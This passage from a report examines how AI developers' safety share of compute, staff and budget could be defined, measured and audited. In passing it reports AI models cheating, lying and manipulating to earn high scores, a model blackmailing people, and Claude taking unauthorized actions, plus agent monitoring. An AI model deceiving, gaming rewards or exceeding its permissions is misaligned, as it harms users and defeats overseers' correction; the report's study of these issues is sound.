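The comparison would still mix research with monitoring, and a figure for one week in July with one announced in August. It would also leave out most of OpenAI's safety work, because the 20% doesn't include the company's alignment research. Monitoring overhead alone doesn't show how much safety research a developer does.

Even when two developers define the safety share in the same way, equal shares could represent very different amounts of work, because developers differ in size. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres have the computing power of about 1.7 million H100 chips, and that Anthropic probably had more than 1 million at the end of 2025. If a developer with 1 million such chips used half of them for research and gave 6% of that half to safety, its safety researchers would have 30,000 chips. The same percentages at a developer with 1.7 million would give them 51,000.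 The number of chips is more useful for estimating how many experiments safety researchers can run, and the share for judging how managers weigh safety against capability.

At Google and Meta, it is hard to tell how much compute the frontier AI laboratories use in total. Epoch AI estimates that the two parent companies together hold roughly a third of the world's compute, but they divide it among frontier AI, cloud customers and other internal uses. Epoch AI thinks it is unclear whether their frontier laboratories use even half. Safety work that took 1% of one company's compute would be 2% of its laboratory's compute if the laboratory used half of the company's total, and 5% if it used a fifth. Outsiders could interpret a published safety share only if the company also stated how much of its compute goes to the laboratory.

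## What do staff counts and budgets add?

A safety team can lose half its researchers while its share of compute stays the same, so a staff count can show changes that compute figures don't. But developers have given outsiders few staff or budget figures. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only one of nine leading developers gave a number for its technical safety staff.

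### Departures from OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, gave one of the few public counts. That August he told Goldman that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 remained. Those who had left included John Schulman, a co-founder of the company. Kokotajlo no longer worked at OpenAI when he gave this count, but he still had friends there doing this work. In the statement Goldman quotes, a spokesperson defended the company's safety record and did not dispute the number.

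Kokotajlo's figures cover one group of people and don't include anyone OpenAI hired in the meantime, so its AGI safety staff may have shrunk by less than half. They also exclude people who worked on the safety of existing models. A year earlier, Leike had thought that probably more than a hundred people at OpenAI were helping to make current models behave well. The same 14 departures would be 11% of the two groups combined (roughly 130 people), instead of 47% of the AGI safety staff. The 47% figure is more relevant to readers worried mainly about AI far more capable than today's, because that staff was working on the problem.

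Counting staff by team name would have given yet another answer. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, the team's headcount fell to zero, but the work didn't stop entirely, because some of the remaining researchers moved to teams where they could do similar work.

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that more safety researchers publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. A prominent resignation is much more likely to make the news than a new hire, so press reports alone can't show whether safety teams are shrinking.

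### Anthropic's transfers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the reinforcement learning, inference and pre-training (the initial stage of training a model) teams. The additional group includes some senior technical team leaders.

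These transfers are better evidence of a real shift than new job titles would be, because they take experienced people away from making models more capable. They are also voluntary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's actions as first steps towards the legislation it proposes, which the company hopes "to formalize over time".

Calculating the share of staff who work on safety after a reassignment requires the number of safety staff beforehand and the total number of staff, as well as the number of people moved. Suppose a developer moves 100 of its 2,000 technical employees to safety. If it had 100 safety staff before, their number doubles and their share rises from 5% to 10%. If it had 500, their number grows by a fifth and their share rises from 25% to 30%.

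Some of Anthropic's transferred staff may also do work that has little to do with alignment. Mathur reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing outside software with its own. The total of 100 includes both engineers who rewrite software to keep hackers out and those who study whether models deceive people. If 70 of them worked on security, only 30 would be left for alignment and the other projects.

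How long people stay on safety work also matters. Anthropic postponed pre-training from November to January, so some of its pre-training staff may have had less to do in the meantime. A staff count a few months after that training begins would show whether they had gone back to pre-training.

A pause in training can raise safety's share of compute without changing its share of staff. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, on unreleased models for several weeks. Like OpenAI's pause, this one could have raised safety's share of compute by itself. But the engineers who build the environments stay on the payroll during a pause, so the staff share changes only if managers reassign them.

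Even a sincere claim about effort is hard to interpret without numbers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction of our efforts" to AI risks. That could mean a large share of its researchers but a small share of its compute. He counted informing the public about the risks as part of these efforts, so the fraction may also include people who do no technical research.

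### What developers told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety twice a year. In its survey for the Summer 2026 edition, it asked companies to describe any teams focused mainly on technical safety research and to give the approximate number of technical staff. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that five of the nine companies completed the survey and that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

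Only Z.ai gave a headcount, "10+". Its team works on immediate product safety (such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards), which the survey distinguished from longer-term research. OpenAI named two leaders and listed eight subteams and projects. Anthropic and Meta named teams but did not give their sizes, and the published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind.

Even complete answers wouldn't have produced a staff share, because the question didn't ask for each company's total technical staff. That part of the survey also didn't ask about compute or budgets. The counting instructions were ambiguous too. The survey asked for full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety would count as one. But it also instructed companies to count each person once, by their main team, so the same two people would count as zero if they mainly belonged to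 a product team.

A company that withholds a number may have a small team, or it may not want competitors to know how large the team is. Outsiders can sometimes learn something useful without a precise count. For example, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A team may still exist, since xAI did not answer the institute's survey, but the company could easily rebut the finding by naming the team and its members.

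### What a headcount leaves out

Safety work is often spread across a company, so the measured safety share of staff depends on the counting rule. A developer with 100 technical employees might have ten who work full time on the safety team and another 30 on other teams who spend a third of their time on safety. The safety share is then 10% if only the safety team counts, 20% if staff are counted by the time they spend on safety, and 40% if everyone who does any safety work counts.

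| Counting rule | Safety staff | Staff share |
|---|---|---|
| People whose main team is safety | 10 | 10% |
| Time spent on safety | 20 | 20% |
| Anyone who does some safety work | 40 | 40% |

Counting the hours staff spend on safety comes closest to measuring the work done, but it relies on timesheets or estimates, and people may disagree about how to classify the same work. Counting staff by their main team is simpler, but the developer could quadruple its safety share by moving the 30 into a safety department without changing anyone's daily work.

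Headcounts also treat everyone as equally influential. Schulman's resignation lowered Kokotajlo's count by one, the same as a new graduate's would have.

A large safety team may also lack the authority to stop a release. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises on risks. The institute also says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt deployment independently of executives. A small team that can block a dangerous model may do more for safety than a large one whose advice managers can ignore. Staff counts would be more informative if companies also published who can stop a release and how often they have done so.

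AI agents make headcounts even less informative. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, which staff counts don't include.

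AI agents could lower safety's share of a developer's labour without changing its share of staff. Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers and 900 capability researchers, so safety has 10% of the staff. If its agents do as much safety work as 50 people and as much capability work as 1,000, safety's share of all the labour falls to 150 out of 2,050, or 7.3%.

A staff count could also understate Anthropic's safety work, if its July figures are typical. On the more likely reading of those figures, safety had a larger share of AI-driven research than of research as a whole. An observer would need to know what the agents work on, and compute logs are more useful for that than payroll records.

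### What the accounts reveal about money

Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026, so it had to publish detailed accounts for investors. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted in October that the company had filed its prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Companies can be liable to investors for false statements in a prospectus, so its totals are more trustworthy than those in a blog post. But accounts usually group costs by function, such as research or marketing. Experiments on deception and on improving a model's coding would both come under research, so accurate accounts could still leave the safety share unknown.

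Accounts can at least help with the base. Gan reports that "one frontier lab's 2026 accounts" put at least 73% of its compute spending outside paying customers. That sentence doesn't name the laboratory, but Gan's paper draws on Anthropic's filing elsewhere, so it is probably Anthropic. If all of that 73% was research compute, Anthropic's figure of 6% for safety research would convert to a share of all compute as follows:

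6% × 73% ≈ 4.4%

This is only an illustration, because the two percentages measure different things. Compute "outside paying customers" could include compute used to answer free users or for employees' non-research use of the models. If such uses took 10 of the 73 percentage points, research would account for 63% of compute and safety for 3.8%. But Gan's figure is a minimum. If the true figure were 85% and all of it went to research, safety's share would be 5.1%.

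The 73% is also a share of spending, and Anthropic may pay different prices for chips that train models and chips that serve customers. That figure comes from the company's 2026 accounts, while the 6% covers one week in July.

In Gan's economic model, the 73% affects where the compute for more safety research should come from. Once research takes more than about 64% of compute in the model, customers lose less for the same reduction in risk if the extra safety compute comes from capability research rather than directly from them. A figure from the accounts can therefore matter to a debate about safety spending even if it doesn't separate safety from other research.

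A full budget share would count salaries as well as compute. Suppose a developer spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on research staff, and safety gets 6% of the compute money and 20% of the staff money. Safety then receives $480 million plus $400 million, or 8.8% of the $10 billion budget. Raising its share of staff spending from 20% to 30% would add $200 million and bring the budget share to 10.8%. Raising its share of compute spending from 6% to 8.5% would have the same effect. A reader who saw only the 10.8% figure couldn't tell whether the company had hired more safety researchers or given the existing ones more chips.

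Money does reflect seniority to some extent, because experienced researchers usually earn more, but competition between companies can also push up their pay.

Some large sums cited in discussions of AI safety don't belong in a developer's safety budget. In its survey response to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI mentioned a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation, its nonprofit. That money covers health and curing disease as well as "AI resilience", which includes independent testing, industry standards and safety research. The foundation has promised to invest at least $1 billion of it within a year of March 2026. To use these figures in a budget share, a reader would have to separate the safety money from the health money and decide whether the foundation's spending counts as the company's.

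### Comparing the three measures

| Measure | Ease of audit | Ease of relabelling | Closeness to research done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute share | Logs record the jobs, but someone must judge their purpose | Easy for work that serves both aims, and one large job can change the share | Close for experiments, poor for theory |
| Staff share | Payroll gives the total, and interviews can show who does what | Easy by changing titles or teams, though colleagues may notice | Close for work led by people, poor for work done by agents |
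| Budget share | Auditors check the total, but the safety portion needs separate records | Easy by charging shared costs to safety | Least close, because prices and pay affect it |

One advantage of staff counts is that insiders can estimate them without the company's help. Kokotajlo knew his former colleagues well enough to give approximate numbers before and after the departures. Kahn's article, by contrast, gives no figure for the Superalignment team's compute. A developer that inflates its safety staff count also risks being contradicted by anyone who knows what those employees work on.

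Compute is a better main measure than staff count where safety work depends on large experiments, but staff count is a useful check on it. A budget share adds less than either until developers publish separate figures for spending on people and chips.

Anthropic's transfers could show how well the staff check works. If many of the transferred staff are running alignment experiments, safety's share of research compute should rise above July's 6%. The comparison should wait until pre-training is under way, because its delay could by itself raise the share. If the share is still about 6% then, the new safety staff may be doing security work that needs few chips or struggling to get enough compute, and interviews could establish which.

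## Which work counts as safety work?

Developers and researchers do not agree on which work counts as safety work, and the choice of definition alone can more than triple a safety share. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research compute in a quarter and sorts them into seven categories.

| Work | Units | Narrow definition | Middle definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
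| Interpretability | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 6 | – | 6 | 6 |
| Security | 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Safety training shared with the product | 8 | – | – | 8 |
| Other research and development | 78 | – | – | – |
| Safety share | | 6% | 14% | 22% |

The narrow definition covers research into whether models are safe and how to make them safer. The middle one adds protection against model theft and against the agents the company already runs. The broad one adds training that makes the product both safer and more useful. Two companies doing the same work could report shares of 6% and 22% because they used different definitions.

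If a law required 10%, this developer would break it under the narrow definition and easily meet it under the other two. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's terminology, makes the general point that definitions affect how well legal frameworks work and whether anyone can enforce them.

### The disputed categories

The eight units of shared training are the hardest to place. Much training of this kind relies on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the answers they prefer. The case for counting this as safety work is that it teaches models to do what users mean and to refuse harmful requests, but it also makes a product that people will pay for. In his introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Rob Wiblin calls training on human feedback "a key technique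 that made ChatGPT possible". Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) also object in *Safetywashing* that people prefer smarter models, so a developer that trains on their preferences is training for general ability.

Even the method's safety benefits are disputed. In his lectures, Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, some of those eight units may be making the product more pleasant to use while leaving a worse problem in place.

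Interpretability research could reveal deception that doesn't show in a model's behaviour, so most people who worry about deceptive models would count it as safety work. But knowing how a model works can also help someone build a better one. One researcher might look for internal signs that a model has recognised a test. Another might trace why a model fails at long calculations, so that the training team can fix the fault. A developer could log both projects as interpretability, although only the first is clearly about safety.

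Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives a reason to count these tests as safety work. It describes "precursory capabilities", skills that a model would need before it could do something catastrophic, and arranges them on a scale that runs towards unacceptable risk. Tests for these skills could warn a developer before a model reached that level of risk. But testing a model doesn't by itself make it safer, and a well-scored set of hacking problems is also good material for training a model to hack better. Dean and Larsen class evaluations as internal inference, which they divide between capability and safety according to its effects, so tests can fall under either.

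Hardly anyone doubts that monitoring reduces harm, but people can still disagree about whether it counts as safety work. KSL.com reports that Anthropic screens every action its internal research agents take before they carry it out. In August 2026 it screened more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 actions. Someone who cares about preventing accidents would want to count the compute used for this screening as safety compute. A sceptic would answer that the company could hardly run 30,000 agents without screening them, so the screening should be counted as part of whatever work the agents are doing. If five of the ledger's six monitoring units watch agents that do capability research, the sceptic would count those five as capability work. Dean and Larsen's logs would allow that split, because each monitoring job would carry a pointer to the work it monitors.

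Misuse filters, which block requests such as those for instructions for making a weapon, mostly don't count as research compute. Designing and training them is research, but running them on customers' requests is part of serving customers. They can still make a large difference to safety's share of all compute. They stop real harm, but the compute they use grows with sales. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a slowdown, serving customers rises from 19% of all compute to 51%, and the classifiers that check for misuse rise from 4% to 11%. A developer that counted those classifiers as safety could report that it had nearly tripled this part of its effort, even though much of the increase came from having more requests to check.

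The argument over security is partly about which dangers matter. Anthropic defended a change to its rules on protecting models from theft by arguing that theft contributes little to two of the risks it tracks: amateurs using a model to make weapons, and models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, disagrees on both. He argues that thieves may steal a model because it is valuable, and it could then spread widely. He also argues that a model that speeds up AI research is more dangerous in the hands of a less careful group. On Greenblatt's view, the ledger's two security units reduce serious risks. But a company with secrets worth billions would pay for much of the same protection even if it had no interest in safety.

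People who agree that safety deserves more money disagree about whether to count protection from present harms, such as discrimination, fraud or bad advice to someone in distress. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which introduces a new nonprofit called STABL, favours "a broad portfolio of defenses" in which alignment is only one part. That supports a broad definition of safety, but it doesn't help much in deciding which of a developer's computing counts, because the area the paper considers most neglected is the resilience of society, and most of that work happens outside AI companies. The objection to counting work on present harms is practical. A company that promised research on superintelligence could meet its target with more work on the safety of today's chatbot, as OpenAI could have done under the looser wording of 2024. Reporting the two kinds of work separately would avoid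 this without implying that either kind of harm is unimportant.

### Could benchmarks settle the boundary?

Ren and colleagues, several of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wanted to replace arguments like these with measurements. In 2024 they tested how easily popular safety benchmarks could be used for "safetywashing", by which they mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

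They began with 26 chat models, including versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and 12 benchmarks of general ability in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that the models' scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted mix of benchmarks on which the models differ most. If *z* is a model's rescaled score on a benchmark and *w* is that benchmark's weight, then:

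capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. The researchers then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 100% when two rankings match exactly and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers treated correlations below 40% as low.

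In the table, a positive figure means that more capable models tended to score as safer.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Graduate-level science, used to study human supervision of AI (GPQA) | 77.7% |
| Fair treatment of groups in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
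| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A developer in 2024 could have trained a larger model, watched its TruthfulQA score go up and announced progress on truthfulness. Google DeepMind had already done something similar with BBQ, a test of bias. BBQ uses ambiguous questions to probe for bias and includes questions whose answers are clear from the text as a contrast. Google DeepMind reported scores on the clear questions as a safety result, even though they had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

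Two measures of the same property can even give opposite verdicts. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better, and which is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. A model that always gives 50% confidence on yes-or-no questions and is right half the time has a calibration error of zero, and so does one that gives 90% and is right 90% of the time. But the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.09, purely because the second is right more often. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

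These results are a reason not to count general training on human preferences as safety work just because it improves preference scores. They also show that more capable models weren't automatically more resistant to jailbreaks, so a developer that wanted resistance had to work on it. They provide much less evidence about the narrow definition. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, and their alignment benchmarks measured whether people liked a model's answers, which has little to do with whether the model would deceive them. Their conclusion that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research therefore goes well beyond their data.

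A correlation across models also can't show what a particular project achieved. In Leike's blackmail example, which came after the study, Anthropic had trained the later Claude models not to blackmail people, and those models were also more capable. A chart of Anthropic's models would show blackmail falling as capability rose, and an analyst who relied on it could mistake the effect of a real safety project for a by-product of scale. Ren and colleagues partly anticipated this, noting that a widely adopted safety technique can make a safety score correlate with capability, and they recommended rechecking benchmarks as training methods change. Developers have long since replaced the models in the study, so its figures are better evidence that relabelling is easy than a guide to which benchmarks are sound today.

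Christiano's lectures suggest that one of the trends has lasted. Among the 2024 models, the more capable ones were more sycophantic, and he describes newer models that increasingly deceive people to earn a high score. Ren and colleagues think safety researchers should concentrate on problems that get worse with scale, because larger models won't solve them by default.

The study also gives a reason not to classify work by who does it. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people treat a paper as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it. Sorting jobs in a compute log by department would repeat that mistake. Counting publications instead of compute still requires deciding which work is about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, for example, used a model to classify papers by their titles.

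### Defining capability instead

Westover and Sheffield approach the boundary from the other side. They want laws or voluntary commitments to limit the compute that companies use to improve AI, so they define "capabilities activities" and leave safety as one of the exceptions. They set three requirements for the definition:

- Cutting the compute for these activities substantially must substantially slow AI progress.
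- That must stay true when companies change or redescribe their work to escape the category.
- The definition must be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how it sorts an activity, even if they disagree about how much the activity helps capability.

The simplest definition that meets all three criteria counts everything an AI company does as capability work. Westover and Sheffield start with this definition and add exemptions, which make it somewhat more complicated.

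One exemption is for "narrow safety activities", so that a company under a limit can put its remaining compute into making models safer. Without the word "narrow", a company could justify almost any improvement to a model as a contribution to safety. Another exemption is for "narrow product development". Westover and Sheffield also want to allow outside access to models, because it spreads power and information about what the models can do. A rule that treated serving customers as capability work would push companies to keep their best models for internal use.

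If the definition proved too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider removing the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development. Without them, the ledger's three units of alignment research would count as capability, along with everything else the developer's researchers do. That would be tolerable in a rule meant only to slow AI down, but the developer would have no safety share to report.

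In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would much rather count harmless work as capability than exempt work that speeds up AI. Suppose nobody can tell whether an interpretability project will help the training team. Wrongly counting it as capability leaves the company a little less room for safety research. Wrongly exempting it does more damage to a slowdown, because the company can then expand the project without limit, and so can every competitor that describes its work in the same way. The same preference makes a safety share a cautious figure, so a developer that counted all doubtful work as capability and reported 6% could fairly say "at least 6%".

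Westover and Sheffield's treatment of small jobs carries over less well. They regard activities that need little compute as negligible, so how the definition classifies them hardly matters. Reclassifying the ledger's one unit of dangerous-capability tests would change a capability total of 78 units by just over 1%, but it would cut the narrow safety total by a sixth, from 6 units to 5.

Dean and Larsen have the same purpose but a shorter rule: compute counts as capability if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety. They make an exception for research with "minimal" capability effects. Without it, almost all research would count as capability, since nearly any of it might teach someone something useful. They admit that a crisp definition is hard and that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't use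 the exempt compute for work that greatly improves capability.

Ren and colleagues' rule is stricter than Anthropic's and could push the ledger's share below 6%. Suppose one of the three alignment units goes to methods that help people supervise a model on problems they can't solve themselves. Ren and colleagues record the objection that this is "late-stage capabilities" work, because developers will need such supervision to train models that surpass human experts. If an auditor accepted that objection, the share would fall to 5%.

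The two definitions differ mainly in what someone has to know to apply them. Dean and Larsen's rule depends on a project's effects, which may appear only later. A study logged as safety in January might give the training team an idea in June, after the company has published its January figures. Westover and Sheffield try to avoid this by asking experts to agree on the category, not the eventual benefit. Their approach should produce fewer arguments over each project, but it will sometimes misclassify one.

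Neither definition gives a safety share directly, because work that isn't capability research isn't necessarily safety research. If 10 of the ledger's 78 "other" units were narrow product development, such as adapting a finished model to one customer's paperwork, Westover and Sheffield's exemption could cover them, but they still wouldn't be safety work. A company that reported everything outside capability research as safety would wrongly include those 10 units in its safety share.

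### Does a strict rule punish useful safety work?

Under a strict rule, the 8 units of shared training don't count, however much harm they prevent. Suppose the developer has promised that safety will get 10% of its research compute. Under the narrow definition it has 6 units and needs 4 more. The easiest solution might be to move 4 units from shared training to alignment research. The narrow share would rise to 10%, while the broad share would stay at 22%. If shared training had been preventing more harm per unit than alignment research, the move would fulfill the promise but make the product less safe.

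This drawback is real but smaller than it looks, because training can make a product more useful without making the model more capable. A model that no longer blackmails people is easier to sell but no better at mathematics or programming. Even Dean and Larsen's rule could count the training that removed the blackmail as safety work if its effect on capability was minimal. The strict rule excludes training that also makes the model more able, such as a run that both improves its answers in general and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. If the developer did 3 of the 8 shared units as separate runs that taught only refusals, those 3 could count, and the strict share would be 9%.

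Companies also have a commercial reason to fund safety work that improves their products, since customers can switch to a competitor if a model ignores instructions or invents facts. A study of whether a future model might hide its aims brings in no revenue this year, so a company under commercial pressure would cut it first. A promised share does the most good if it protects that kind of research. This argument for the strict rule is weaker for work with a small commercial benefit and a large safety benefit, because the company might not fund enough of it unprompted and the rule wouldn't reward it for doing so.

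Under the loose rule, the developer's safety share is 22%, already above the 10% it promised, so the promise wouldn't require it to do anything more. Raising the target to 25% would help only if the developer couldn't relabel other work, and the boundary between the 8 shared units and the 78 others is the easiest one in the ledger to move. Nearly all training meant to please users includes some attempt to make answers more accurate or less harmful. The developer could reach 26% by describing 4 more units of that training as shared safety training, without changing any experiments.

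A promise or a legal minimum is therefore better tied to the strict count, with shared training published separately. The developer would still get public recognition for the eight units of shared training, and readers who favour a broad definition could add them back. If the developer then met its target by moving four units out of shared training, as in the example above, anyone comparing the two quarters would see shared training fall from 8 to 4 and alignment research rise from 3 to 7.

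## Could an outside auditor confirm the figures?

An auditor who could read a developer's logs and code and question its staff could probably confirm a safety share closely enough to be useful, unless the company tried to deceive the auditor. In November 2026 Dean and Larsen published a plan for such audits, which they call Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. They designed it for checking promises to slow AI development, which mainly requires measuring capability research. Checking a safety share requires the same records, but different errors matter most.

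### From chip logs to a published split

Under the plan, the company logs every job that runs on its chips and the GPU-hours each one uses. The entry for a research job lists its owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the datasets. It also links to any agent that launched the job and any jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, the log records the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the results were later used in training.

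Dean and Larsen illustrate this with a few invented entries. One researcher uses 96,000 GPU-hours on a training script. Another uses 12,400 on an evaluation script and a set of reinforcement-learning environments. An auditor couldn't tell from the evaluation entry whether the job tested a model's honesty or its programming skill, but would know which code to read and whom to ask.

Next, the company converts hours on different chips to a common unit. This step can change the safety share a lot if safety researchers work on older chips. Suppose safety work uses 100,000 hours on H100s and capability work uses 900,000 hours on a newer chip, so safety has 10% of the raw hours. Counting each hour on the newer chip as two H100-hours lowers safety's share to 5.3%, and counting it as three lowers the share to 3.6%. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios, which would let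 readers redo this step.

AI models and people then sort the jobs, counting research as capability work if it helps capability more than minimally. The company also estimates how much compute was idle, including spare chips, machines out of service and new racks not yet in use. Dean and Larsen give this example of the result:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the results | 2% |
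| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capability research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The figures add up to 100% only if the 2% is separate from the 19%, so serving customers takes a total of 21%. The 2% is listed separately because training on those results helps capability. Counting it as capability raises that share from 64% to 66% of the company's compute.

The company publishes this split with an account of its method, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capability research. These projects are chosen at random, with those that use more compute more likely to be picked. An independent auditor then verifies the disclosure. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides this work into two tasks, confirming that the compute the auditor can see follows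 the claimed split and that the company isn't using other compute out of the auditor's sight.

### How accurate would the audit be?

Dean and Larsen think the basic method wouldn't withstand the pressure of a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to evade it. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. They base this on reasoning about how companies might cheat and which checks would stop them, not on a trial with a real company's logs. They published the plan quickly and write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

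An error of 6% would be tolerable in an audit of a slowdown. If it means six percentage points of all compute, the true share for capability research in the example could be anywhere from 58% to 70%, and an auditor could still easily confirm a cut to 20%. But the true share for other research, the 4% that includes safety research, could be anywhere from zero to 10%. If the error is instead 6% of each figure, other research would take between 3.8% and 4.2% of compute, which is precise enough for almost any pledge. A company that publishes an audited safety share should therefore give a margin of error for that share as well as for the whole disclosure.

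A company can misreport its split by leaving compute out of the ledger or by putting work in the wrong category. Hidden compute is the more serious problem for a slowdown, because the company can use it for the research it promised to cut, but the categories matter much more for a safety share. In the example, other research takes 4 of the 68 units of research compute, or 5.9%. If the company moved 2 units of capability research into that category, the share would rise to 8.8%. It would have to hide about 23 of its 64 units of capability research to get the same rise. An auditor of a safety share should therefore spend most of the time finding out what the jobs were for.

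### What a sample of 30 projects can show

The random sample lets outsiders check the categories without reading every entry. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the compute labelled as non-capability work is really capability research. Since each draw picks projects in proportion to their compute, it has a probability *p* of landing on a mislabelled one. The chance that 30 independent draws include at least one is:

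1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰

If 10% of the compute is mislabelled, the chance is 96%. If 2% is, it is 45%.

Large deceptions are much harder to hide if the auditor weights the random selection of projects by compute. Suppose one of 100 projects is mislabelled and uses 10% of the compute. If every project were equally likely to be chosen, a sample of 30 would include it only 30% of the time.

Reviewers who draw a mislabelled project may not recognise it, because a company can describe a project truthfully and still make it sound more like safety research than it is. If a share *p* of projects is mislabelled and reviewers recognise each one they draw with probability *r*, the chance of catching at least one in a random sample of 30 falls from 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰ to 1 − (1 − *pr*)³⁰.

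| Mislabelled part of the compute | Reviewers recognise every case | They recognise half | They recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 26% | 6% |
| 10% | 96% | 79% | 26% |
| One third | Over 99.9% | 99.6% | 64% |

The bottom row is more realistic than it looks. When the developer in the earlier example inflated its safety share from 4% to about 6%, mislabelled compute made up about a third of the compute labelled safety. A sample of that work would almost certainly include some of it, and even reviewers who missed nine cases out of ten would probably catch the developer. So although a small safety share is easy to inflate, auditors could detect a substantial inflation fairly easily.

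Smaller exaggerations are harder to catch, but they distort the share less. If reviewers who can recognise any mislabelled project find none among the 30, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of the compute is mislabelled. If the reported share is 6%, the true share would then be at least 5.4%. If the reviewers can recognise only half of mislabelled projects, the limit rises to about 19%, and the true share could be as low as 4.9%.

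Regular disclosures improve the odds of catching mislabelled projects. Even if only 2% of the compute were mislabelled, four fortnightly samples totalling 120 draws would have a 91% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. The improvement is smaller if reviewers keep making the same mistake, since reviewers who accepted a misleading description in March would probably accept it again in April.

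The auditor should draw the sample, because a company that chose its own projects could leave out the doubtful ones. Reviewers also need to read the code and talk to the project owners instead of relying on descriptions. They should sample other categories as well, since a sample of non-capability research would miss capability research that the company has logged as serving customers. The logs may contain less evidence there, because they omit transcripts from customers with "zero data retention", whose inputs and outputs the developer doesn't keep.

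Reviewers may struggle to judge even the projects they can see in full. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that regulators will find it very difficult to separate safety research from capability research, because companies know much more about their own projects and most research probably mixes the two. The group, which also published Lifland's article, would have companies publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would then fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. But a company might also keep its best code and methods out of its safety experiments for fear of leaks, which would make those experiments less relevant to its real models.

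### Finding compute outside the ledger

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what people can verify now or in the near future. The amount is easier to verify than the allocation because an auditor can compare a developer's compute logs with chip purchases, cloud contracts and electricity bills, and look for large gaps.

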